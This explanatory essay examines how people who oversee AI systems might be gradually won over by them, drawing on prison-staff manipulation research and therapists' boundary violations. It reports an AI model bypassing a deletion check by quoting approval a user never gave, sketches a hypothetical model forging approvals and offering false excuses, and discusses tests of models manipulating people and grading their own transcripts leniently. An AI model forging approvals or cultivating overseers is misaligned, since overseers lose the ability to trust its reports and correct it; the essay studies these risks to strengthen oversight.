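# How the people who oversee an AI can be gradually won over by it

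## Who oversees an AI, and what being won over means

The overseers of an AI system are the people who test it, monitor it, rate its answers, restrict it or approve its release. The supervised party is the AI system or, in older professions, a prisoner, patient or informant. Overseers fail for many ordinary reasons, such as too little time or authority. A less familiar reason is that some gradually come to take the supervised party's side. Prisons, clinics and police forces have dealt with this for decades. At AI companies it is so far mostly a worry, with little direct observation to support it.

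Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An organisation must assign someone to monitor the system and step in when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. They divide the work into three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns and have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. One person can hold two of these roles.

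### The overseers at an AI lab

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes most of these jobs in its public documents. Raters are the largest group. In the 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it engages workers through outside platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that roughly 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges with the models in the eleven months to April 2026. That averages about 2,700 exchanges each, though the real distribution is surely uneven. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations as well as score fixed sets of answers. One rater has very little influence, but a leaning that thousands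 of raters share can end up in the model.

Red-teamers attack a model to find out what harm it would help with. For Mythos 5.1, panels of biologists and chemists worked through weapons scenarios and scored the model's help on a fixed rubric. The rubric still left room for judgment. Two of the chemists rated the model level with its predecessor, and a third gave it a zero. Red-teamers' contact with a model is intense and short, with one exercise lasting 16 hours. Some of the biologists had also tested the previous model, though, so regular testers spend more time with the models overall.

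Staff evaluators run the longer investigations and decide which findings count as worrying. For the alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, they generated tens of thousands of test transcripts to check whether the model lies, cheats or evades control. Experts read hundreds of them by hand, over many person-days, and AI models helped with the rest. An older Claude model then reviewed the draft assessment for omissions. Machine reviewers have biases too. Mythos 5.1, for example, graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

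Other staff review the model's activity inside the company when monitoring software flags it as suspicious. They have to judge whether each case is a breach, a bug or a misunderstanding. In one case described in the system card, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model got past the check by quoting approval that the user had never written. These reviewers may seldom chat with the model, but they can spend every working day reading records of its activity.

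The researchers who shape a model's character probably know it best. Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, asked Amanda Askell, who leads that work for Claude, whether talking with the model felt like talking to someone or to something. Askell answered that neither quite fitted. She also said she had felt a bit bad that Claude cannot remember their interactions. These remarks are signs of long acquaintance, but they are not evidence that it has influenced any decision. Still, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, the same team develops Claude's persona and tests whether the models stay honest and harmless. Several Claude models also contributed to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the text that sets out Claude's character.

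Of the people who oversee an AI, managers have the most power, but their official role involves the least contact with it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rulebook for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and make the resulting deployment decisions. They base these decisions on a written report and the comments on it, though they could also use the model all day for other work.

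Outside evaluators can work at a distance from an AI company or from inside it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced models, has recently done both. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from October 2026, was based only on the company's written report. The same month, six METR employees got desks, equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, METR published a study done with a high level of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

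The existing rules on independence concern closeness to the company that makes the AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out equity in the company and financial or operational dependence on it. The Responsible Scaling Policy also lists family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes with Anthropic's staff as conflicts. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to the company to check it, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The policy's list of conflicts does not include closeness to the model.

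### What counts as being won over

An overseer has been won over by an AI when her contact with it leads her to decide in its favour more often than the evidence warrants. A rise in approvals doesn't prove this, since the AI may have improved. An overseer who has been lenient with everyone since her first day hasn't been won over either, because her leniency didn't come from contact with the AI.

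Nadia, a hypothetical reviewer, checks flagged actions by one coding model. In January, whenever the model quoted someone's approval, she looked for the original message. In June, the model deletes some files and quotes a colleague's approval, and she clears the flag without looking for the message. There are at least four ways this change could have happened.

Perhaps she kept a record as she traced the last 400 quoted approvals, found that all of them were genuine, and now spends her time on other things. Her trust is then based on evidence. She would start tracing approvals again if she found one forgery, and a newcomer who saw her record would also stop checking.

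A reviewer might see "approved by user" in the summary at the top of the screen and never open the log. This is automation bias, and she would do the same with any tool, including one she disliked.

The model might instead write in its note that the colleague gave approval in a meeting. The explanation is false but plausible, and she believes it. The model has persuaded her once, but the next morning she goes back to looking for messages.

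In the last version, Nadia searches, finds no message, and clears the flag anyway. After six months, she thinks this model means well and the monitoring team is heavy-handed, and she does not want a block on the model's record. She would have blocked it if the same log had come from another company's model. If she does this regularly, she has been won over.

The excess can be estimated by comparing Nadia with a fresh reviewer who has the same logs. If he would clear 80 flags in 100 and she clears 92, the gap is 12. But some of that gap may come from things Nadia has learned about the model over six months that he doesn't know. Cases whose right answer is already known make a better test.

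Identification and attachment are states of mind that can lead to an overseer being won over. Identification is coming to see the supervised party's interests as one's own. Attachment is an emotional bond that makes separation from the other party distressing. A reviewer can have either without being won over; for example, she may be very fond of a model and still block it whenever she should.

### Automation bias, the nearest neighbour

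Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, whether or not they like the machine. It has been studied for much longer than taking an AI's side has. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recounts that the psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two sorts of error it produces: people follow wrong advice (commission), and they miss problems that the machine did not flag (omission). According to research cited in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it affects experts as well as novices, and training alone does not prevent it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

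One way to measure whether reviewers have been won over is to count the cases in which they first judge correctly and then give way to a wrong output. That count doesn't distinguish reviewers who stopped checking from those who saw the error and excused it. People also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, so a reviewer may be lenient without trusting the AI.

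The border between automation bias and being won over is also blurry because automation bias can itself grow with contact, as months with a machine that is usually right make people complacent. The two differ in where the error occurs. In automation bias the checking fails, whereas an overseer who has been won over may check perfectly well and then give the supervised party a benefit of the doubt that nobody else would get.

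### Manipulation and drift

An overseer can be won over in two ways. In the first, the AI deliberately builds a relationship with the overseer and then exploits the trust. Anthropic watches for this capability. The upper tier of its "harmful manipulation" category requires, among other things, that a model can build relationships by itself, exploit trust and shift a person's beliefs over a long period without the person noticing. In the tests for Mythos 5.1, a version with reduced safety training ran two simulated social-media influence campaigns and scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because Claude played the targeted users, and only human participants can show whether a person comes to trust the model. None of the targets was an overseer, either. The Responsible Scaling Policy does address the manipulation of overseers, saying that once AI systems do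 much of the risk analysis, analysts should allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated key evidence.

The second route is drift, which nobody intends. Part of it can happen only in the person, without any change in the system. A person works with the same system for months, gets used to its manner, puts effort into it, and starts to interpret its lapses charitably.

Training can add to this, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge them by signals such as user approval, but a tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently. If developers count that approval as success, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny. This loop can arise whenever what people approve differs from what is correct. The paper cites work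 in which sycophantic models sided with users more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted them for it. It presents the loop as a potential failure and does not measure it in a working lab.

So an account of drift can leave open whether a model has motives or wants anything at all, because it rests on facts about people and about what training rewards. If a lab could prove that its model never schemes, that would rule out deliberate manipulation by the model, but drift would continue as before. Likewise, if an overseer has become lenient, that is not evidence that the model was trying to make her so.

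### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and her co-authors make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." In their account, overseeing an AI requires attention, skepticism, skill in the underlying task and a working grasp of what the system is doing. A capable AI agent takes over the activities that maintain those abilities. It also produces plans, tool calls and reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for approval. People respond by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for instance, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. As a result, overseers are least prepared for the rare cases that matter most.

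People who rely on automation can lose the skills they need to oversee it, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. A 2014 study cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Oversight procedures also weaken. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes the human moving from approving each action, to watching a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. This happens partly because people become complacent and partly because an approval step looks like a bottleneck when the machine finishes in seconds.

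One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and her co-authors reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the person to authorise it. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will fix the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. A third objection is that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated this and that laws require oversight now. Their argument seems right about attention and skill. It is weaker on how fast the damage comes, because it relies on self-reports, early studies and research on people who use AI for their own tasks, who may differ from full-time overseers.

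Being won over by an AI is a matter of allegiance rather than capacity. A worn-down reviewer misses a forged approval, and would miss it from any model in the queue. A reviewer who has been won over sees the forgery and excuses it, but only for one model. She may be rested and very skilled, and her skill may even help her find the excuse. The two cases look identical in the approval log. Breaks and practice should help the worn-down reviewer, but there is no obvious reason why they would change the other reviewer's loyalties.

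### Terms and evidence from older professions

Some of the vocabulary for this comes from clinics, prisons and intelligence work, and some from the safeguards that supervisors use:

- A *boundary crossing* is a departure from a professional's usual role that does no harm and may help, in a distinction that psychiatrists drew for therapists.
- A *boundary violation* is a departure from the role that harms or exploits the other party, or that compromises the professional's duty.
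- *Countertransference* means the feelings a clinician develops toward a patient, which can distort judgment.
- A *handler* is an intelligence or police officer who runs an informant, and the informant is the *source*.
- *Rotation* means moving overseers to other work after a fixed time.
- A *planted test case* is a known bad item that somebody slips into an overseer's normal work to measure how many the overseer catches.

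Prison officers, therapists and handlers offer useful precedents for overseeing an AI because their work has the same structure. Each spends months with one party, has discretion over what happens to it, and answers to an institution that sees only part of the contact. These professions also have long records of failures to study. AI companies already borrow from such precedents. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI labs, he cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, in a passage that Gyges quotes.

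The sources differ in what they can establish. Prison training manuals describe the warning signs that staff are taught to look for, but give little idea of how often staff are won over. Interviews and clinical studies give a closer view of how a professional is gradually won over, though mostly through people who agreed to talk or were caught. Official inquiries reconstruct a single disaster in great detail, but don't cover cases where the handler stayed honest. Experiments on persuasion and attachment can isolate a cause, usually over days or weeks. Studies of auditors and inspectors provide evidence on whether rotation and independence help. Reports from people who test AI systems are the most direct evidence, but there are few of them.

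## Prison training manuals and research on staff and prisoners

For more than forty years, prison services have taught staff how prisoners win them over. Trainers still cite *Games Criminals Play* (Allen and Bosta, 1981), which describes how a prisoner gets a member of staff to break rules for him, starting with very small ones. Researchers have since interviewed prisoners who did this, and have read the files of staff who went along with it. Their work supports some of the teaching, but the evidence is more limited than the manuals' confidence suggests.

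### What prison services teach

Allen and Bosta divide the process into selection, setup and play. Eliasar Herrera, a former officer who now works for the US Federal Bureau of Prisons, summarises the sequence in Corrections1's *Influence behind bars is inevitable. Don’t surrender*. A prisoner first picks an officer who seems empathetic, overworked or fair. In the setup, he builds rapport through light conversation. The play begins when the officer bends a small rule, because they now share a secret.

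Tom is a hypothetical officer in his first year on a busy wing. A prisoner called Reed has plenty of time to watch the staff, and he notices that Tom explains his decisions and often works double shifts. One evening Reed tells Tom he is the only fair officer on the wing. Tom is pleased, and he now has a reputation to keep up. Over the next month they talk about football and about a new shift pattern they both think is stupid. Reed asks for a toilet roll, then for some bin bags, which Tom would give to anybody.

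Then Reed says that his daughter is ill and that he has used up his phone calls. Tom lets him make one from the office, and leaves it out of the log because he would have to explain it. Nothing bad happens. Two weeks later Reed asks for a roll of tape, and Tom gives him that too. After that, Reed asks him to post a letter from outside the prison, and Tom refuses. Reed calmly remarks that a manager would probably be interested in the phone call.

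Each favour is only slightly bigger than the one before, but owning up keeps getting harder for Tom. If he had reported the call that night, he would have had an awkward conversation. Now he would have to explain the call, the missing log entry, the tape and why he said nothing for a month.

Tom allows the phone call because Reed has won him over. He likes Reed and gives him something he would refuse to other prisoners. Once Reed makes the threat, it is blackmail, and Tom might post the letter even if he hates him. An overseer of an AI could easily be won over in the same way, since that requires only friendly contact and some discretion over what to allow. Blackmail would also require the AI to remember the favour and be able to tell somebody about it.

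Herrera says that something like the early part happened to him. One prisoner came to his office asking for toilet paper, and the next day for trash bags. Each time the man smiled, thanked him and tapped three times on the desk or the door frame. Before long, Herrera heard the taps and thought of him as "the respectful one." Herrera explains this with neurolinguistic programming, a set of ideas with little scientific support. Ordinary familiarity would explain it just as well. He doesn't report that the man ever asked for anything improper. His other explanations, which come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion, have better support. People tend to return favours, and they try to live up to what others say about them, so telling a staff member that he is fair can lead him to make an exception.

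At San Quentin, a California state prison, volunteers received a pamphlet on the subject called "Downing a Duck". In prison slang, a duck is someone who is easy to fool. Lindahl's *Intimacy, manipulation and maintenance* (2011) describes how the prison let in volunteers from the San Francisco Bay Area from the mid-1990s to run educational and therapeutic programmes, and how their arrival disrupted the norms for how people in the prison dealt with each other. Allen and Bosta warn that the officers who care too much often face the greatest risk, and by their account the volunteers were ideal targets because they had come to help.

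*Power and Control Tactics Employed by Prison Inmates* (Elliott, 2006) gives a longer list, of twelve tactics: testing, diversion, extortion, disreputation, negotiation, rumor clinic, revenge, ingratiation, splitting, boundary intrusion, sphere of influence and solidarity. Elliott, who had worked in prison mental health for 31 years, illustrates all of them with one prisoner, "Larry", whom he calls the quintessential con man. Larry is an odd basis for a general lesson, since Elliott notes that most prisoners use only some of the tactics. Much of the list also doesn't involve winning people over. Extortion and revenge, for example, rely on fear. The tactics much closer to what Reed did are ingratiation and solidarity.

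Much of the training is about prisoners who simply lie. Cornelius, in *The Art of the Con*, draws on more than 27 years at a county jail in Virginia. In one example, a prisoner says that someone is threatening him and asks to move to a particular cellblock, where he has a friend. One counsellor sympathises and moves him. Another phones the block, learns he is lying and disciplines him. Cornelius also describes three convicted murderers who spent four months digging a tunnel from under a prison greenhouse. They told officers that the soil they dug out was peat moss and rich topsoil, and the officers took it home for their gardens.

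The counsellor who picked up the phone was checking a claim at its source, as Nadia, the hypothetical reviewer of a coding model, did in January when she still looked for the original message behind each quoted approval. This habit protects against any liar, but it helps less once an officer has become fond of the prisoner, because he may feel that checking would be an insult.

All of this comes from practitioners' experience. Allen, Bosta, Elliott, Cornelius and Herrera saw patterns in cases that went wrong, and they may well be right. But they did not compare the officers in those cases with officers who handed out toilet rolls, chatted about football and never broke a serious rule, and there must be many of those. Suppose that 95 of a prison's 100 officers do small favours, and that the only one who ends up smuggling phones is among them. The smuggler started with a small favour, but 94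 other officers did small favours and never smuggled phones, so small favours are a very poor warning sign.

### What 32 prisoners told interviewers

For *Prison Guard Predators*, Worley, Marquart and Mullings (2003) interviewed 32 prisoners face to face. A prison system in the American South had investigated these prisoners for inappropriate relationships with security officers, in cases from 1995 to 1998. They found that the prisoners shared many attitudes and were very persistent in trying to start these relationships, but fell into three types with different motives and behaviour.

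A later review by Evans, Smyth and Worthington (2025), *What aspects of staff, prisoner and systemic attributes…*, describes the prisoners' motives. Some wanted a romantic bond with a member of staff. Some wanted contraband, for the profit and dominance it brought. Others enjoyed compromising staff and embarrassing the prison, and they were more likely to pursue non-officer staff than officers.

So at least some prisoners really do carry out the selection step in Allen and Bosta's sequence. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how often it works, because the researchers chose prisoners whose relationships had already come to light, which leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Prisoners may also exaggerate their own skill, and some of these men believed that women who work in prisons are looking for a man. Evans and colleagues add that the accounts may be inaccurate because the interviewers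 relied on handwritten notes. The study also has only the prisoners' side, and the officers might have described the same relationships differently.

In *Preventing Fatal Attractions*, Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) interviewed 32 prisoners face to face to study what these relationships lead to and how prisons could prevent them. The sample size, method and kind of prisoner match those of the 2003 study, so these are probably the same interviews. If so, the later paper adds the prisoners' views on prevention but isn't a second test of whether prisoners are persistent. Robert Worley, a former guard, wrote or co-wrote many of the American studies in this field, often from the same Texas data, so the field has fewer independent findings than the number of papers suggests.

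### Which staff were at risk

There is little research on boundary violations by prison staff. Kelly and Potter (2023) searched worldwide for peer-reviewed articles in English on the subject, published from 2001 to 2022. They found 20, according to Frow-Jones's *Prison Staff Wrongdoing* (2024). Frow-Jones's own search for work on police misconduct over the same years found 361. Kelly and Potter's scoping review covered every kind of violation, and they recommended that future reviews also assess the quality of the studies.

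Evans and colleagues reviewed research on sexual relationships between staff and prisoners. They started with 783 articles and kept 12, all from the United States. Eight were qualitative, three gave descriptive statistics and one combined the two. None was an experiment, and seven relied entirely on what prisoners said.

Most of what the review reports about vulnerable staff comes from one study. Marquart and colleagues (2001) read the personnel files of 508 employees whom a prison system had punished for breaking a conduct rule, and interviewed 12 supervisors. Staff who broke the rule had often gone through a separation, domestic violence, a bereavement or their children leaving home, and some were bored. Other studies in the review point to staff who felt inadequate at work and had grown distant from their colleagues. Demographic studies have picked out staff who were young, single, female,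 less educated and new to the job.

This differs from the advice in the manuals. Allen and Bosta's advice implies that prisons should worry about their kindest officers, while the personnel files suggest worrying more about an officer who is getting divorced and has nobody at work to talk to. Some officers fit both descriptions. But files on punished staff cannot show how common divorce was among colleagues who stayed out of trouble, and prison officers in general may have difficult home lives.

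The finding most relevant to AI overseers is about how staff came to see the prisoner. Six of the 12 studies describe what Evans and colleagues call "us and us" thinking, in which staff and prisoners start to feel like one group. Marquart and colleagues thought the most important part was that the employee recast the prisoner as an ordinary person who happened to be in prison. After that, staff tended to disregard the prisoner's history. This is identification, and Nadia did roughly the same thing in June when she stopped giving weight to the forged approval, even though she had the evidence in front of her.

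*Professional boundaries in corrections* (Cooke and colleagues, 2019) helps explain why this happens to people who know better. Officers and prisoners spend long hours in the same building and share some of its hardships. An officer may find that life hard to describe to his family, but the prisoner already understands it. Cooke and colleagues also borrow the clinical idea of countertransference, since an officer can respond to a prisoner's helplessness by becoming his protector. The damage can spread well beyond the two people involved, as it did at the Clinton prison in New York in 2015, where it led to an escape.

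An officer can become lenient without any prisoner planning it. The sociologist Gresham Sykes argued in *The Society of Captives* (1958) that the job itself pushes officers towards leniency. Managers want a quiet wing, and an officer cannot enforce every rule all day, so he gets into the habit of overlooking things in exchange for cooperation. A training course that covers only deliberate manipulation, such as Reed's campaign against Tom, would leave out this drift, which is a large part of how officers become lenient.

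Frow-Jones found something similar in a thesis on England and Wales, using a survey and interviews with staff at two men's prisons. Frow-Jones describes three types of offender, predatory, disillusioned and unintentional, and rejects the idea that wrongdoing comes only from people who set out to make money. The thesis also treats wrongdoing as a continuum on which minor lapses can lead to serious ones, which psychologists call a slippery slope. The types are based on what staff believed about their colleagues and themselves, so they show that insiders recognise such people, but not how common each type is.

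### Who made the first move

In the manuals, the prisoner is nearly always the one who manipulates the other. The interviews by Worley and colleagues agree with this, but much of the other research doesn't. Four of the studies that Evans and colleagues reviewed dealt only with women in prison, and they found that staff often used their authority to get sex. Some prisoners were afraid of what would happen if they refused. In other studies, both male and female prisoners went along with it in return for protection. Marquart and colleagues found both patterns in their files. Men on the staff were more often after power and sexual gratification, while women were more often in love and hoping to reform someone.

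Evans and colleagues could not tell whether staff or prisoners had proposed the exchanges in which prisoners received contraband or lighter treatment for sex. The answer seems to depend heavily on whom the researchers asked, since people investigated as manipulators described manipulating staff, while women who had been abused described abuse. Evans and colleagues hold that a prisoner cannot consent, whoever proposes the exchange, because the officer has power over the prisoner.

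The studies can also only examine cases that somebody detected. Frow-Jones cites a 2006 BBC report on a leaked police document, according to which staff and prisoners in England and Wales were in more than 500 inappropriate relationships. In 2017/18 the prison service disciplined 12 people for such a relationship. The two numbers are more than a decade apart and the leaked one may be wrong, but if it is roughly right, most relationships are never detected. Detection also depends on whether managers want to know. In one of the American studies, reports were not properly investigated because supervisors feared a scandal.

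Undetected cases probably differ from detected ones, and might involve more experienced staff who know where the cameras are. The files also leave out officers who were approached and said no, so nobody can work out how often an attempt succeeds. An officer who writes slightly kinder reports on a favourite prisoner for ten years may never do anything that anyone would investigate. There is very little prison research on such officers, although they are the closest match to an AI reviewer who has been won over.

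### The figures for England and Wales

In 2020, prison officers under investigation for inappropriate relationships with prisoners numbered 51, and by 2024 the figure was 144, according to The Independent's *Huge increase in prison officers investigated for relationships with inmates*. Official figures from March 2026 look quite different. In an answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Justice's *Prison Officers* (2026), the number hardly changes:

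| Year (April to March) | Officers investigated | Officers penalised |
|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 40 | 12 |
| 2020/21 | 45 | 11 |
| 2021/22 | 28 | 14 |
| 2022/23 | 39 | 17 |
| 2023/24 | 40 | 19 |
| 2024/25 | 42 | 23 |

The Ministry of Justice counts officers up to the rank of custodial manager whose investigation finished within the year. Freedom of information replies that also include the support grades below officers give similar totals, 43 for 2019/20 and 49 for 2023/24. One guess is that the newspaper's total includes unfinished investigations, or a wider range of staff and allegations. Until someone explains the gap, it would be unwise to rely on the claim that cases have nearly tripled.

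The Ministry's figures do show penalties rising from 30% of the number of investigations to 55%. Criminal convictions of officers over relationships with prisoners rose from none in 2020 to 15 in 2025, according to a second answer from the Ministry of Justice, although the pandemic had slowed the courts in 2020. This pattern looks more like the result of investigators building stronger cases, or managers becoming stricter, than of a sharp rise in new relationships. It could also mean that the relationships had become more serious.

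Dismissals of prison and probation staff for all kinds of misconduct rose from 181 in 2022 to 397 in 2024, according to Prisoners' Advice Service's *Number of Prison and Probation Staff Dismissed for Misconduct Doubles* (2025). The Ministry says the rise is due to a stronger anti-corruption unit catching more people. It has an obvious interest in saying so, since the alternative is that its prisons have got worse, but it could still be right. *Jail Sex Squad* (Warburton, 2026) reports that, according to the officers' union, the service is sending in extra investigators. More investigators would find more cases even if staff behaviour had not changed.

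Most critics blame inexperience. Gallant, a former prisoner, writes that by late 2023, 41% of officers had been in the job for under three years, compared with 2% a decade earlier. The Independent Monitoring Boards, the volunteers who watch over each prison, told MPs that almost half of the officers at Wandsworth prison in London had less than a year's experience, and that their managers were often new too (IMB, 2025). Recruits get eight weeks of training, and some are teenagers who have only had Saturday jobs, according to *Naive officer recruits taken advantage of by jail kingpins* (Martin, 2025).

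It is plausible that an 18-year-old officer would be easier to win over, but testing this explanation would require the rate of cases at each length of service. If 41% of officers are new, about 41% of cases should involve new officers even if experience makes no difference. Experience doesn't guarantee that staff will resist. In May 2025 a judge sentenced Kerri Pegg to nine years in prison for misconduct that included a relationship with one of her prisoners. Pegg had been a prison governor and a "rising star" in the service, according to The Guardian's *Low morale and manipulation* (2025).

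Weak vetting is the other common complaint, and the union wants more checks. Vetting could catch a recruit who joins to smuggle phones, or who already has a boyfriend on the wing, but it can't do much about someone like Tom, who was honest when he started. If contact with prisoners changes staff, the service would have to vet them again after a year or two.

### Whether teaching suspicion does harm

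An officer who treats every compliment as the start of an attempt at manipulation is unlikely to be good at the job, because prisons depend on officers and prisoners getting along. Criminologists use the term dynamic security for the safety that comes from staff knowing prisoners and treating them with respect, rather than from walls and locks. Evans and colleagues cite research linking good relationships to less misconduct by prisoners (Reisig and Mesko, 2009) and to better wellbeing (Slotboom and colleagues, 2011). Alison Liebling, a British criminologist, puts the relationship between staff and prisoners at the centre of how a prison works.

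Lindahl reports that prisoners at San Quentin insisted it was the best place in California to do time. The prison had also let in all those volunteers, whom the pamphlet warned about manipulation, and they may have been part of the reason prisoners liked it.

This evidence supports the view that good relationships matter. It is weaker evidence that they cause the good behaviour, because a prisoner who keeps out of trouble is also easier to get on with. It also does not show that teaching officers about manipulation damages these relationships, since an officer might be just as friendly after the lesson as before.

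Suspicion could also backfire by making staff hide things from each other. Reed's threat only works because Tom is afraid of his manager. If the service treats every friendly lapse as the start of corruption, Tom has more reason to keep quiet about the phone call, which gives Reed more power over him. There is some evidence for this. One study in the review by Evans and colleagues found that former prison employees had felt unable to ask for help after minor lapses. One said the prisoner's power grew as things went further, which made it harder to report. Frow-Jones found that staff held back from reporting wrongdoing because they feared retaliation from colleagues and thought nothing would be done.

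The trainers reply that staff should be friendly within limits. Herrera says that rapport is fine but counterfeit rapport is dangerous. When prisoners asked him personal questions, his stock answer was "What, are you writing a book? Skip my chapter," which kept the conversation light without revealing anything. He also advises officers to make only decisions they would be comfortable explaining to a supervisor, and wants colleagues to talk openly about attempts to manipulate them.

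Hamilton's "boundary seesaw" (2010), a model for staff who work with offenders, is a more formal version of the same idea. Care sits at one end and control at the other. An officer who moves too far towards care becomes over-involved and too trusting, while one who moves too far towards control becomes rigid. Hamilton counts both as failures and recommends care with explicit limits. This seems the right aim, and it answers the objection that officers can avoid being fooled only by being cold. But it gives an officer little help in deciding how to respond when a prisoner says that his daughter is ill, because, as Evans and colleagues point out, no definite line separates one part of the seesaw from the next.

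### Whether the training works

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether manipulation training makes staff any harder to win over, though there is plenty of material on the subject. The National Institute of Corrections, a US government agency, lists a podcast, a training video and a handbook excerpt, alongside research papers. *Working With Manipulative Inmates* (Cornelius and Rosetti, 1992) is a 239-page correspondence course that explains game playing from both sides and ends with a test. The test can show whether an officer remembers the course, but not how he will respond when someone flatters him six months later.

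The closest evidence from England and Wales on teaching prison staff about manipulation is a set of evaluations from September 2024 of a £100 million security programme. The programme aimed to make staff more resilient to corruption, but also to block phones, stop smuggling and disrupt organised crime. Because it was so broad, its results are a poor guide to what a lesson on manipulation achieves.

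Police said Olivia Williams began relationships with several prisoners shortly after she joined the prison service, took phones into the prison and passed on confidential information. According to the North West Regional Organised Crime Unit, she and another offender, named Bates, had completed initial training that covered corruption. These cases show that the training doesn't always work, but they can't show whether it reduces corruption, because if every recruit takes the course, every offender will have taken it too.

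Training also tends to rely on colleagues to notice when someone is slipping, but this can fail when colleagues collude. The North West Regional Organised Crime Unit said that two officers at Buckley Hall prison, Gascoyne and Walton, worked together to hide what they were doing.

A proper trial would be hard to run, mainly because detected cases are rare. The public service runs 105 prisons and finishes about 40 of these investigations a year. In a trial that gave a new course to ten prisons and withheld it from ten others, each group would normally have around four investigations over a year. If the course halved the number, the result would be two against four, a difference that could easily happen by chance. A good course might even raise the number at first, because staff would report approaches they used to keep to themselves.

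Planted test cases would avoid this problem. A prisoner working with the researchers could ask officers for a small favour that breaks a rule, such as an unlogged phone call, and the researchers could count how many officers agreed and how many reported it. Several hundred requests would be enough to detect even a modest effect. Prisons would have to let the researchers deceive staff to some extent, and officers who found out might trust their managers less. The request would have to come months after the course. It would also have to come from a prisoner the officer already knew and liked, because a stranger's request would only test whether the officer knew the rules.

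## Clinical studies of therapists who lose professional distance

Psychotherapists have written far more than prison officers about how a professional loses distance. They spend hours alone with the same patient, sometimes for years, and many are trained to examine their own feelings about that patient. The comparison with overseers is imperfect, because a therapist should be on the patient's side. When therapists lose their distance, the patient usually suffers, whereas a lenient officer or AI reviewer mostly endangers other people. But in all these jobs, the professional starts making exceptions for one party and finds a good reason for each one.

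### Boundary theory

The American psychiatrists Gutheil and Gabbard, in *The Concept of Boundaries in Clinical Practice* (1993), list nine areas in which a therapist can depart from usual practice: role, time, place, money, gifts and services, clothing, language, self-disclosure and physical contact. Role is the essential one, and they suggest testing it by asking, "Is this what a therapist does?" Writing a letter on a patient's behalf can be fine, but one therapist took a patient's side in a dispute outside the therapy by writing to the patient's employer to rebuke him for giving the patient too much work.

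One therapist sent flowers to a patient who had given birth after years of apparent infertility, which was a harmless boundary crossing. But the same act can be a crossing or a harmful violation, depending on the circumstances. Driving a patient home in a blizzard is probably a crossing in a prairie town, but less clearly so in a city with a subway, or if the therapist also offers lifts in mild weather. Gutheil and Gabbard also ask whether the therapist and patient can discuss what happened afterwards, since doing so often removes the potential for harm.

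According to the theory, serious violations usually begin with small ones. In a common sequence, therapist and patient start using first names, and then personal conversation begins to take up the session. Pats on the shoulder become hugs. They meet outside the office, then over lunch, then for dinner and films, and finally they have sex. Sessions may also run longer or take place at unusual hours. One psychiatrist visited a hospital patient from two until six in the morning, which he blamed on his schedule, and the relationship later became sexual.

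Gifts create obligations, and therapists sometimes give them for reasons they don't notice. One therapist offered a crying client a tissue from a leather case and impulsively told her to keep the case. In supervision, the therapist came to see the gift as a bribe to head off the client's anger. Even a cup of coffee can lead to a gift in return, as when a patient who accepted some brought doughnuts to the next session.

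Secrecy lets the exceptions grow because nobody else can object. Gutheil and Brodsky (2008), in *Preventing Boundary Violations in Clinical Practice*, advise therapists to worry about anything they feel they can't write in the patient's record. Tom, the hypothetical prison officer, reached this point when he left Reed's phone call out of the log.

### A therapist who said too much

In *Misuses and Misunderstandings of Boundary Theory in Clinical and Regulatory Settings* (1998), Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who had been distracted through a long, frustrating session and felt that nothing she said had helped. As they got up, the patient asked where she was going the following week. Without thinking, she told him that she was going to Colorado to visit her mother, who was very ill. He said he was sorry and left looking worried.

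She realised immediately that she might have burdened him with her own problem. On reflection, she concluded that she had felt guilty about being so little use to him and wanted him to forgive her. She had made the remark for her own benefit, though it sounds like an ordinary answer to a polite question.

After her week away, the therapist told the patient she probably shouldn't have burdened him and suggested they explore his reaction. He said his mother had always confided her problems to him, and that the same thing seemed to be happening again. The discussion helped the therapy, so Gutheil and Gabbard count the episode as a boundary crossing.

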